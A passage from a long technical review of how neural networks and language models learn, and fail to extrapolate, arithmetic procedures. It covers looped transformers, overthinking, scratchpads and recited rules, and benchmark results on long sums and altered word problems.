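All twelve successful LSTM runs were on tasks that need only a fixed number of states. The machine solved nine tasks, including binary addition. In 15 of its 45 runs it never fitted the task; these runs covered multiplication, square roots, sorting, bracketed arithmetic and solving equations. He and Wu had predicted the first three of these failures, because they knew of no procedure that could do those tasks with three counters while keeping pace with the input. They also wrote a multiplication controller by hand. It was exact up to length 100 when it could take about *n*²/2 extra steps for an input of length *n*, but scored at most 52% without them.

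The comparison with LSTMs and transformers flatters the machine somewhat, since neither had an external memory. Delétang and colleagues' tape network, which did, had already scored 100% on binary addition. The new machine's clearest advantage is that its memory can grow after training without affecting the rule. Its counters run in cycles, so they return to the same value after *L* steps, and a look-up further back than that can find the wrong record. In reversal, the first *L* answers should be right and the others right half the time by chance, so the predicted accuracy on *n* random binary symbols is

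(*L* + (*n* − *L*)/2) / *n*.

For *L* = 60 and *n* = 500, the formula gives 56%. The measured accuracies were within 0.27 percentage points of the formula on average. He and Wu also gave the trained machines counters with a cycle of 1,062,347. The machines then reversed strings of a million symbols without an error, including machines trained on strings of at most five symbols.

Addition needed more varied training. Machines trained on sums of up to ten symbols had learned a version of quus, which went wrong more often in the higher digits. Machines trained on sums of up to twenty symbols got 99.2% to 100% of sums of two 100-digit binary numbers exactly right. Their accuracy at lengths 41 to 500 was between 97.5% and 99.1%, so the longer examples seem to have removed nearly all of the wrong rule.

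### Looped transformers

Each pass through a looped transformer's block processes every position in the text at once. One pass therefore doesn't have to correspond to one column or one symbol, and the network has to learn how to divide the computation among passes.

Looped transformers can learn to add binary numbers longer than those they were trained on, but not reliably. *Stabilizing Extrapolation in Looped Transformers via Learned Stochastic Stopping* (2026) compared them with ordinary transformers of 3 and 60 layers. The ordinary networks fitted the training lengths but were much less accurate on longer sums in every run. The best looped runs stayed accurate on substantially longer sums, but accuracy on long inputs had a standard deviation of 9 to 12 percentage points between runs, compared with less than one point for the ordinary networks. The accuracy curves also use whichever loop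 gave the best result for each network, and a user could not identify that loop without knowing the answers.

Kohli, Parthasarathy and colleagues (2026) explain in *Loop, Think, & Generalize* why sharing weights should help. They trained networks on 40,000 invented facts, each linking one entity to another, and on questions that chain two facts together. Five per cent of the facts appeared only on their own during training. Transformers without loops never learned to chain these facts, whether they had four layers or eight. A network that used the same four layers twice made real progress, and one that used them four times learned the task sooner. In an ordinary transformer, the second fact in a chain has to be available in the later layers, but training on single facts does not lead the network to store it there. A looped network stores it once and can use it on any pass. The same difficulty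 arises when a network has learned a unit rule in only one column.

### Following a permutation one hop at a time

In *Inside the Loop*, Sesodia, Sock and colleagues (2026) examined what each loop computes. Their network receives a shuffled list of which point follows which in a cycle of 16 numbered points. Given a starting point, it must output the point reached after up to 15 hops. The experimenters know every intermediate point, but the training loss covers none of them.

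They compared a block of four layers looped eight times with a stack of 32 separate layers. Both apply 32 layers to each problem, but the looped network has 3.2 million weights and the stack has 25.7 million. The table shows how many seeds learned all 15 hop lengths.

| Training | Looped network | 32 separate layers |
|---|---|---|
| Learning rate 0.001 | 5 of 5 | 0 of 5 |
| Learning rate 0.0003 | 5 of 5 | 4 of 5 |
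| Learning rate 0.0001 | 1 of 5 | 1 of 5 |
| Learning rate 0.001, extra loss on intermediate layers | not tested | 2 of 5 |

The stack can therefore represent a solution, but it learns one under fewer conditions than the looped network does. With 32 points, where the return route is never shorter, the stack learned only one hop in each of three seeds. The looped network learned six hops in one seed, one hop in another and none in the third.

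Linear probes showed that the looped network worked through the route gradually. On an eight-hop problem with eight loops, the points became readable one after another, roughly one loop apart. The first hop took about two loops, and a later loop made up for this by covering two hops. In two of three seeds, a network with sixteen loops also made about one hop per loop and left its spare loops unused. A network with four loops made several hops in each. In the stack trained at the lower learning rate, by contrast, no point after the start of a four-hop problem was readable in the first 25 layers, and all of them became readable between layers 26 and 30.

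To test whether the looped network uses these intermediate points, Sesodia and colleagues ran it on two problems with the same cycle but different starting points, and copied the state from one run into the other partway through. If the copied state holds the current position, the network should finish the route of the problem the state came from. In two seeds, it did so every time when the state was copied after the second loop, and in a third seed, when it was copied after the sixth. The result has limited generality, because when the state came from a problem with a different cycle, the network continued from the copied position in only one of five seeds.

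The test used only hop lengths that had occurred in training, so it provides evidence about learning a step-by-step method but not about applying that method to longer problems. Longer problems may be difficult for the four-loop network because training fitted its step to a fixed number of loops. Nobody has tested whether more loops would continue the route correctly.

### A loop with the order of steps built in

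Ito, Puri and colleagues (2026), in *Universal Transformers for Circuit Computations*, obtained perfect results by restricting what the loop can do. Their network evaluates expressions in which every operation has its own brackets, such as ((7 + 8) × (2 + 3)) modulo 10. Each loop does four things:

1. It keeps a running count along the text, adding 1 for an opening bracket and subtracting 1 for a closing one. The highest count marks the innermost brackets.
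2. It lets information move only within each of those bracketed parts.
3. It looks up the result of each part in a small learned table.
4. It replaces the part with its result and leaves the rest of the text alone.

In the example, the first loop turns both 7 + 8 and 2 + 3 into 5, and the second turns 5 × 5 into 5. The network stops when no brackets remain. Its designers fixed this order of work and forced its internal values to be whole numbers, which prevents small errors from building up. The network had to learn which symbols to count, how to move information within a part, and the table of results.

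The network for arithmetic has only 924 weights. After training on expressions with one or two levels of brackets, it solved every test problem at depths from 3 to 30, and it learned the task with all ten random seeds. Versions for logical formulas and for operations on lists did equally well with nine seeds out of ten, on problems as long as 41,389 tokens.

Ito and colleagues also trained standard looped transformers on the same examples, with three position codes, and gave them the number of loops each test problem needed. The table gives the range of accuracies across the three codes, for runs that had learned the training depths.

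| Task for the standard looped network | Chance | Depth 2 | Depth 3 | Depth 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic modulo 10 | 10% | 73–100% | 10–23% | 0–5% |
| Logical formulas | 50% | 98–100% | 50–61% | 12–48% |
| Operations on lists | 10% | 97–100% | 37–43% | 7–12% |

Sharing weights and running the right number of loops did not produce a step that worked at the next depth. On arithmetic, only one seed in five learned even the training depths.

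The successful network never receives a new value, because every intermediate result is a digit from 0 to 9. Two digits and an operation make 110 cases if the order of the digits doesn't matter, so even shallow expressions can cover all of them. The method also depends on the brackets, which mark where each operation begins and ends. According to the paper, the method does not directly support long addition, where each carry depends on the columns before it.

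### Too many iterations

In another experiment by Kohli and colleagues, repeating a learned step more times helped some networks solve harder problems, up to a point. They trained networks on chains of up to 12 facts and allowed more loops during testing than in training. A network trained with six loops reached chains of 14 facts, and one trained with eight loops reached 19. Networks trained with four loops or fewer gained nothing from the extra loops.

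Beyond a certain number of loops, the answers got worse. The gap between the score of the right answer and that of the highest-scoring wrong answer rose to a peak and then fell steadily, even for short chains. Researchers call this overthinking. Varying the number of loops during training slowed the decline but did not stop it. Kohli and colleagues also tried stopping early, once the answer had stopped changing and the network assigned it a high probability. Checking only whether the answer had stopped changing often ended the looping too soon.

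Yang, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Extrapolate in Depth with Looped Transformers*, derived such a decline mathematically for a simplified looped transformer. The task is to decide which points in a graph are connected by some route. Each loop triples the distance over which information has spread, so too few loops leave distant points looking unconnected. The output also contains a uniform part, which is the same for every pair of points and carries no information about the graph. After *t* loops, the informative part has been multiplied by

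*γ*<sup>(3<sup>*t*</sup> − 1)/2</sup>,

where training determines *γ*. If information has not finished spreading after the *K* loops used in training, the informative part still contains an error, and shrinking that part slightly reduces the loss. The best shrinkage at that point is

*γ*<sup>(3<sup>*K*</sup> − 1)/2</sup> = *κ*/(*κ* + *δ*),

where *δ* is the average remaining error and *κ* is the average number of separate pieces in a training graph, minus one. Any remaining error therefore makes *γ* slightly less than 1.

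This hardly matters in training but compounds quickly with more loops. Suppose *K* is 3 and the informative part keeps 99% of its size after three loops. The exponent is 13 at that point and 364 after six loops, 28 times as large, so the informative part falls to 0.99<sup>28</sup>, or about 75%. After eight loops it is down to 8%. Eventually the uniform part dominates and the network marks unconnected points as connected.

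As a result, the network works only within a limited range of loop counts. In one example, Yang and colleagues trained a network with three loops on paths of four points. With six loops it correctly recovered all the connections in paths of 16 points, but it failed with too few or too many. In theory, training with more loops widens the range, because it leaves less error to compensate for. In practice it can also make training stall, and networks trained with six or eight loops sometimes barely improved on their starting weights. The formulas apply to a network without several standard transformer components, so they give one explanation of overthinking, which may not apply to Kohli and colleagues' networks.

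### How a learned step wears out

In *Beyond the Training Horizon*, Liang, Jin and Pan (2026) looked for the cause inside two kinds of looped transformer. The networks received a starting entity and a list of relations to follow in order. They trained on inputs of up to 12 tokens and still worked on somewhat longer ones.

In the first kind, where the number of loops matched the length of the input, one fixed position held the current entity while attention moved along the list by one relation per loop. A direction in the network's activity distinguished relations still to be used from those already used. When the experimenters gave relation 14 the activity of a used relation, the network applied that relation correctly only 9.4% of the time. Adding the direction back restored accuracy to the usual 93.8%. The signal was about 28 units up to relation 15 but had weakened to 9.1 at relation 23.

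The state at the fixed position also deteriorated on long inputs, even for relations that the network could handle in shorter ones. On 30-token inputs, the network made the right next hop only 5.5% of the time for relations 12 to 19. When Liang and colleagues replaced the state at that position with the state from a 20-token version of the same problem, accuracy rose to 83.6%. The network still had the rule for each hop, but the longer input had made the state unsuitable for it.

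The second kind of network was trained with a random number of loops and left each intermediate entity at its own place in the text. After a few more loops, an entity could still be readable but no longer usable, so readable information is not enough for a procedure to continue. One entity stayed readable 96.9% of the time, while the average score for the next hop fell from 0.650 to 0.038.

Neither kind of network recovered well from mistakes. If each step goes wrong with probability *h* and errors are never corrected, the chance of completing *K* steps correctly is (1 − *h*)<sup>*K*</sup>. At a 1% error rate, this chance is 67% for 40 steps but 0.7% for 500. A network that fails on long inputs may therefore have learned nearly the right step, although the measurements suggest that the per-step error rate also rises with length.

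Success on long inputs can also be a misleading test of a repeated procedure if the answer doesn't depend on the whole input. In another task, Liang and colleagues had the networks repeatedly multiply a number by the next one in a list and add 1, keeping only the remainder after division by a fixed modulus. With modulus 10, if the last two multipliers are 5 and 2, any starting number *s* becomes 5*s* + 1 and then 10*s* + 3, which leaves 3, so the network could ignore everything before those two multipliers. A prime modulus allows no such shortcut as long as the multipliers are not zero. The first kind of network extrapolated on all five composite moduli but only one of the three primes, and the second kind on several composite moduli but none of the primes. With modulus 50, the first network could give correct answers on longer lists even though most of the early intermediate values were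 barely readable.

### New values with familiar steps

Most of these tests make the problem longer but keep the symbols familiar. *What Limits Recursive Reasoning Models* (Shakhvalieva, Kharchev and colleagues, 2026) includes a test with new values instead. Recursive reasoning models are small networks that apply one block many times to refine an internal state. In this test, they are given three to eight digits from 1 to 9 and a final value, and must find the operations that produce that value. For the digits 3, 4 and 5 and the value 35, the answer is addition and then multiplication, because (3 + 4) × 5 = 35.

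The final values in training were between 0 and 101. The tests used new combinations of digits, with final values either in that range or between 102 and 201.

| Model | Values 0 to 101 | Values 102 to 201 |
|---|---|---|
| Network without recursion | 78.5% | 7.5% |
| Hierarchical Reasoning Model | 92.0% | 13.8% |
| Universal Reasoning Model | 95.6% | 28.5% |
| Tiny Recursive Model | 98.8% | 36.2% |
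| Shakhvalieva and colleagues' model | 96.3% | 71.2% |

Repetition helped on the new values, but the details of training mattered at least as much. The gradient passed back through only some of the last repetitions, and the experimenters varied which ones. One choice scored 99.6% inside the training range and 17.9% outside it. The choice they adopted scored 96.3% and 71.2%, although the gradient passed through the same number of repetitions. Choosing between the two models by their scores inside the range would therefore have selected the one that did much worse outside it. Each figure comes from a single seed.

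The new values are only about twice as large as the old ones, and the operands are always familiar digits. The model also receives the large value and searches for operations that fit it, instead of calculating it. How the value is written may also matter. The longest problems take 19 tokens, which is consistent with values being written digit by digit. If so, 100 and 101 were the only three-digit values in training, and a 2 in the hundreds place was new.

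In the same study, Shakhvalieva and colleagues tested the model on additional steps in the Game of Life. A grid of live and dead cells changes repeatedly under a fixed rule, and the model has to give the grid after a certain number of changes. The test used new starting grids and up to ten more changes than the model had seen for a given grid. The model averaged 65.8%, almost the same as its 66.1% within the training conditions, whereas new values in the arithmetic task lowered its score by 25 points. This comparison is rough because the model may have practised the longer runs on other grids. Extra repetitions at test time also improved results only a little in the Game of Life, but clearly in arithmetic.

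## Writing the steps out, and what language models do with unfamiliar numbers

A language model without loops can repeat a learned step by writing each intermediate result in a scratchpad and reading it back. When the model writes these steps as ordinary reasoning, researchers call them a chain of thought.

Each token a model writes gives it another pass through its layers, so longer sums get more computation. Whatever it writes, including any mistake, also stays in the text as exact symbols, so a written carry does not fade from column to column as it can in a recurrent network.

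### One sum in three formats

Hu and colleagues compared three ways of training a model to add, and illustrated them with 59 + 13.

| Format | What the model reads | What it writes, in outline |
|---|---|---|
| Direct answer | 59 + 13 | 72 |
| Scratchpad | 59 + 13 | 9 + 3 + 0 = 2, carry 1; 5 + 1 + 1 = 7, carry 0; 72 |
| Recited rule | 59 + 13 and a short program for column addition | each line of the program as it applies it, with the new values, then 72 |

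With the recited rule, the model works roughly as follows:

1. It writes the operands as lists of digits, [5, 9] and [1, 3], and sets the carry to 0.
2. It quotes the instruction that removes the last digit of each list, gets 9 and 3, and writes the shortened lists [5] and [1].
3. It quotes the instruction that adds the two digits and the carry, and gets 12.
4. It puts 2 in the result and sets the carry to 1.
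5. It repeats these steps with 5 and 1, gets 7, finds both lists empty and stops.

A model that answers directly has to write the 7 before the 2, so it must work out the carry without writing anything down. The scratchpad reduces each step to one of the 200 unit rules, but the model still has to find the right digits. In the eighth column, it must look further back in each operand than it ever did in training on five-digit numbers. The recited rule avoids this because the next digits are always the last ones in the newest lists. However, it requires rewriting both lists after every column, which takes 132 digits for a 12-digit sum and about a million for a 1,000-digit one.

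### What recited rules achieved in 2024

Hu and colleagues trained two models on sums of numbers with one to five digits, using about 500,000 examples for Llama-2-7B and only 100 for GPT-3.5. The version of Llama-2-7B that recited rules got 91.1% of nine-digit sums right, while the scratchpad version got less than 40%. The version of GPT-3.5 that recited rules got over 95% of 12-digit sums right, more than 40 percentage points above its scratchpad version.

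The models always chose the right instruction but sometimes carried it out wrongly, typically when removing a digit from a list. Given [9, 0, 7, 6, 9, 3, 7], a model should write [9, 0, 7, 6, 9, 3], but occasionally it dropped the 3 as well. These errors became more common with longer numbers. If they were equally likely in every column, the accuracies would correspond to about one error per 100 columns for Llama-2-7B and at most one per 230 for GPT-3.5.

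The scratchpad didn't always help. After training on 100 examples, GPT-3.5 did worse with a scratchpad than when it answered directly, though it did much better after 5,000. Hu and colleagues suggest that the scratchpad disrupted an existing way of adding, since GPT-3.5 could already get 46.2% of 15-digit sums right by answering directly. The triangular patches of errors in GPT-2's held-out square showed that the scratchpad did not make it apply its column facts flexibly.

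### Limiting what each step can read

Later methods try to prevent slips by giving the model less to read at each step. *Sketchpad* (Mohsenvand, 2026) uses an extreme version of this idea with Qwen3.5-0.8B, a small model that reads images as well as text. An ordinary program lays the sum out on a grid and, for each column, shows the model a picture of three cells, which hold the carry and the column's two digits. The model gives the column's total, and the program records it and moves to the next column, passing on no other information.

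For 59 + 13, the model first receives a blank carry cell, a 9 and a 3, and outputs 12. It then receives a carry of 1 and the digits 5 and 1, and outputs 7. It stops when all three cells are blank. The carry cell can be blank or 1, and each digit cell can be blank or hold any of ten digits, so addition has 2 × 11 × 11 = 242 possible inputs. Long multiplication, division, square roots and greatest common divisors bring the total to 2,446.

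The model got 12 of these views right before the extra training and all of them right afterwards. Each step depends only on its view, so a model that is right on every view is right on numbers of any length. Mohsenvand proved this in Lean, a language for computer-checked proofs, assuming that the surrounding program lays out the problem correctly. The model is close to the hypothetical column-by-column learner whose behaviour a finite set of sums could determine, except that the designer supplied the movement between columns.

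An ordinary chain of thought can't be checked this way, because each step can depend on everything written before it. For any finite set of tests, Mohsenvand constructs a model that passes them all and fails on a longer problem. The model looks up every step correctly, but one attention head adds a small push towards a wrong answer. The push grows with the length of the text and becomes large enough to change the answer only on problems longer than any in the tests. This is another version of quus, in which the length of the text determines when the answers go wrong. The theorem shows that such models can exist, but not that trained models resemble them.

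### Long sums answered at once

Bie, Dick and colleagues (2026), in *AI-rithmetic*, asked several models, including GPT-5, Claude Opus 4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro (all released in 2025), to add two numbers and write only the answer. They used 100 random problems for each length from 1 to 100 digits. Every model that worked without code became much less accurate as the numbers got longer, and most got a noticeable share of the problems wrong by 20 digits. The paper does not give the models' reasoning settings, so some may have done hidden working before answering.

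Misalignments and close carry errors accounted for 87.9% of Claude Opus 4.1's mistakes, 62.9% of GPT-5's and 92.4% of Gemini 2.5 Pro's. In a misalignment, the model adds the operands as if one were shifted by one or more places. For 555,555 + 123,456, a shift of one place gives 5,679,006 instead of 679,011. In a close carry error, the model carries from a column that adds up to 9, or fails to carry from one that adds up to 10. Imprecise estimates of a column's total would cause close carry errors, and the neurons that respond to ranges of operands could well produce such estimates.

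Close carries occur in about a fifth of all columns, so a 75-digit sum has about 15. Bie and colleagues found that errors on them were often nearly independent, so accuracy falls with the number of close carries much as it does with the number of uncorrected steps in a looped network. A model that got 2% of close carries wrong would get about 74% of 75-digit sums right.

Digit misalignment depended partly on how the numbers were split into tokens. GPT-5 reads digits in groups of three, with one or two left over when the length is not a multiple of three. It was more accurate when none were left over, so it could do better on a 99-digit sum than on a 98-digit one.

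### Long sums and products after written reasoning

Newer models do far better when they can reason in writing first. On 31 October 2026, Mohsenvand gave ten language models 20 problems at each of several lengths and allowed up to 32,768 tokens for the reasoning and answer combined. The table shows how many of the 20 answers were exactly right for seven of these models and for Sketchpad. All the models in the table used written reasoning.

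| Model | Sums, 10 digits | 30 | 100 | 300 | 1,000 | Products, 10 digits | 15 | 20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 20 | 20 | 20 | 18 | 19 | 20 | 20 | 20 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 20 | 20 | 20 | 19 | 17 | 20 | 20 | 20 |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 20 | 20 | 20 | 18 | 9 | 20 | 20 | 20 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 20 | 20 | 19 | 18 | 2 | 20 | 20 | 20 |
| Mistral-Large-4 | 20 | 20 | 14 | 7 | 0 | 20 | 20 | 7 |
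| gpt-oss-120b | 20 | 20 | 10 | 0 | 0 | 20 | 16 | 3 |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 18 | 12 | 8 | 1 | 0 | 14 | 6 | 7 |
| Sketchpad | 20 | 20 | 20 | 20 | 20 | 20 | 20 | 20 |

Many of the low scores are due more to the token limit than to mistakes in arithmetic. DeepSeek-V4-Pro ran out of tokens on 17 of the 1,000-digit sums, and Gemini 4 Argon on eight. GPT-6.1 Sol and Claude Opus 5.5 never ran out. Their seven wrong answers were complete and looked just like the correct ones, but had between 1 and 637 wrong digits.

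GPT-6.1 Sol gave three wrong answers in 26,000 columns of 300- and 1,000-digit addition. If each wrong answer began with one slip, the model slipped about once every 8,700 columns, a large improvement on the models of 2024. The samples are small, though, and 20 right answers out of 20 are compatible with a true accuracy of about 86%.

Written reasoning helps only if the model can finish it. The untrained Qwen3.5-0.8B multiplied 15 of 20 pairs of two-digit numbers correctly when it answered immediately, but only 3 when it wrote out its reasoning, because it ran out of tokens on the other 17.

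Mohsenvand did not test the leading models without reasoning, so the results don't show how much of their improvement comes from writing out the steps. *Efficient numeracy* gives a more direct comparison for models from 2025.

In *Efficient numeracy in language models through single-token number embeddings* (2025), models with and without extended reasoning were excellent at addition. On multiplication, division and powers, no model without extended reasoning scored above 60% on a measure of closeness to the right answer. Models with extended reasoning did better, but used between 5,000 and 30,000 tokens on a single calculation. *Numeracy in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that Gemini did worse on some tasks at its highest reasoning setting than at its lowest, despite using 21.3 times as many tokens.

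### Answers computed by code

A model can avoid doing the arithmetic itself by writing code and running it. Gemini 2.5 Pro with code execution was the only system in Bie and colleagues' test whose accuracy did not drop significantly with length. It still made some errors, either because it did not use the code tool or because it copied the result wrongly. In a word problem, the model also has to choose the right calculation before code can help.

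### Changing only the numbers in a word problem

A model that has memorised a published problem should do worse when only the problem's numbers change. In *GSM-Symbolic*, Mirzadeh, Alizadeh and colleagues (2024) tested this with GSM8K, a widely used set of school mathematics problems. They turned 100 of the problems into templates, generated 50 versions of each with new names and numbers, and tested 25 models on them.

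For 21 of the 25 models, the score on the original problems differed from the average score on the new versions by more than one standard deviation, and was usually higher. Changing the numbers lowered accuracy more than changing the names did. Scores also varied between the 50 sets of new versions, by about 15 points for Phi-3.5-mini. Mirzadeh and colleagues suggested that the models match problems to similar ones from training instead of reasoning formally, and that some of the test problems may have been in the training data.

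The variation between sets is weak evidence for this. If a model has an 82% chance of solving each problem, independently of the others, its best and worst scores across 50 sets of 100 problems will typically differ by about 17 points. The ICLR blog post *Towards more rigorous evaluations of language models* makes this objection and tests the drop for each model separately. Three of the 25 models did significantly worse on the new versions, one did significantly better, and the other 21 did not differ significantly. Taken together, the models showed some evidence of a small drop.

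The new numbers were also harder. In one published template, the original problem has 62 toys, while the new versions have between 100 and 500. An ICLR Blogposts article estimated that Phi-3.5-mini would get all three additions in this problem right 86.6% of the time with numbers close to the originals and 82.1% with the new ones. This 4.5-point gap is about three-quarters the size of the model's overall drop of 5.9 points, although it comes from a single template.

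Długosz, Oliveira and Díaz-Rodríguez (2026), in *The Importance of Being Statistically Earnest*, confirmed that the new versions contain larger numbers overall. They retested 20 of the open models with a method that accounts for differences in problem difficulty. Performance changed significantly in eight models, before any correction for the number of models tested. In four of these, the change was no longer significant once the analysis accounted for number size. When the models wrote code instead of calculating, larger numbers no longer predicted more errors.

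Only two of the eight models, Gemma-2-9B and Mathstral-7B, showed a drop that Długosz and colleagues could explain only by patterns learned in training. Even this is uncertain, because the drop disappeared when they reworded the examples in the prompt. All eight models had fewer than 30 billion weights, so the results give little evidence about the largest systems.

Mirzadeh and colleagues also added irrelevant remarks to the problems, such as a note that five of the kiwis someone picked were smaller than average. Accuracy fell by up to 65%, and GPT-4o dropped from 94.9% to 63.0%. *Revisiting GSM-Symbolic* (2026) repeated this test with new remarks on GPT-4o, Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Haiku 4.5. It found a similar drop at first, but only 117 of the 945 remarks were clearly irrelevant. On those, accuracy fell by no more than two points, which could be chance. These results include the same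 version of GPT-4o, so newer models cannot fully explain the smaller drop. However, the strict filter may have left remarks that were unusually easy to ignore.

*Testing LLM Arithmetic Reasoning Generalization with Automatic Numeric-Remapping Attacks* (2026) automatically replaces the numbers in problems that a model has already solved. This focuses on cases where memorisation could have helped, but the selection itself also causes a drop in accuracy. A model that had memorised nothing but had a 90% chance of solving any version would score 100% on the selected originals and 90% on the new versions.

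Changed-number tests also provide little evidence about value extrapolation, though they can detect a memorised answer to a known problem. A number like 347 is easy to mistake for an unseen operand because it is new to the story about toys, but it has probably occurred many times in the training text.

### Numbers that are common in training text

Some evidence suggests that language models do arithmetic more accurately with numbers they have encountered more often in training. *Impact of Pretraining Term Frequencies on Few-Shot Reasoning* (2022) tested GPT-J on addition and multiplication, and counted how often each first operand occurred in the model's training text. Accuracy correlated strongly with frequency. *Pythia* (2023) repeated the analysis on models of different sizes with the same design and training data, counting occurrences only in the text each model had been trained on so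 far. The correlation appeared in the larger models, perhaps because the smaller ones were too poor at arithmetic for frequency to make a difference.

A procedure should work equally well for common and rare numbers, so this is evidence that those models don't use one. But frequency is hard to separate from difficulty, because small and round numbers are more common in text and also easier to calculate with.

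Even early models learned something more general than particular sums. In *Investigating the Limitations of Transformers with Simple Arithmetic Tasks* (2021), models already trained on text needed about a tenth as many examples to learn 60-digit addition as models that started from random weights. The training on text also helped with addition in base 19, which hardly ever appears in ordinary text.

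*Language Model Probabilities are Not Calibrated in Numeric Contexts* (2024) suggested that the effects of frequency were less uniform. It tested whether models gave suitable probabilities to two numbers mentioned in a text. When the numbers differed more in how common they were, models trained only on text tended to give less suitable probabilities, but models trained to follow instructions tended to give more suitable ones. The study estimated how common the numbers were from a public collection of three trillion tokens, because the models' developers had not published details of their training data.

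The same lack of data makes it hard to repeat the original test on current models. But their results on long numbers show that accuracy no longer depends on having encountered the whole operand. There are 9 × 10<sup>19</sup> numbers with 20 digits. Three trillion tokens of text would contain only one in 30 million of them, even if every token were a different 20-digit number. Yet GPT-6.1 Sol, Claude Opus 5.5, Gemini 4 Argon and DeepSeek-V4-Pro each got all 20 products of such numbers right. Frequency could still affect answers that a model gives without written steps.

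### Whether following a written procedure counts as having learned one

A person who adds long numbers on paper has learned column addition, even though the paper holds the carries. So using written text as memory shouldn't count against a model. It matters more which parts of the procedure the model supplies itself.

| Method | Column facts | Order of the steps | Finding the digits |
|---|---|---|---|
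| Scratchpad | the model | the model | the model |
| Recited rule | the model | a program in the prompt | the model |
| Sketchpad | the model | mostly a fixed program | a fixed program |
| Code | the computer | the computer | the model copies the operands |

A model that writes its own scratchpad is the strongest candidate for having learned a procedure. A model that recites a rule and follows it has learned to carry out instructions, and its weights need not contain the order of the steps. Hu and colleagues regard rule-following as a general skill that models may acquire from varied text, and found that stronger models needed fewer examples to apply it to addition. When they gave models detailed rules without further training, the rules helped on unfamiliar tasks but not on familiar ones.

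The 100 examples that GPT-3.5 received also can't have taught it all of column addition. A hundred sums of up to five digits contain at most 500 columns, and 500 random columns would leave out about 16 of the 200 unit rules on average. The model must have learned many of these rules earlier, so it mainly learned from the examples how to use them in order.

A model that writes correct steps may still have found the answer in some other way. *How Post-Training Influences Verbalized Algorithmic Computation in Language Models* tested this on Olmo-3-7B at three stages of training, with sums of two, four and six digits. The last stage was reinforcement learning, which rewarded correct answers. Only the model from that stage gained significantly from written reasoning, by 6.2 percentage points. When each version read another's reasoning before answering, all three did best with text from the final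 version. The benefit therefore came largely from the text itself rather than from a special ability to read it.

The study also blocked the model's access to particular parts of its own text. In the final version, blocking statements about carries changed the later output more than blocking random statements did. Probes could read the carry inside the network, but attempts to change it there mostly failed. Replacing the activity just before a column's calculation never produced the expected answer in 64 trials, and a more flexible method succeeded in only 12.5%. The evidence that the model's procedure uses the written carry is therefore stronger than the evidence that it uses the carry found by probes. But blocking statements about carries had a similar effect on the version from before reinforcement learning, which did not show a comparable gain in accuracy, so a model can depend on its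 written steps and still add badly.
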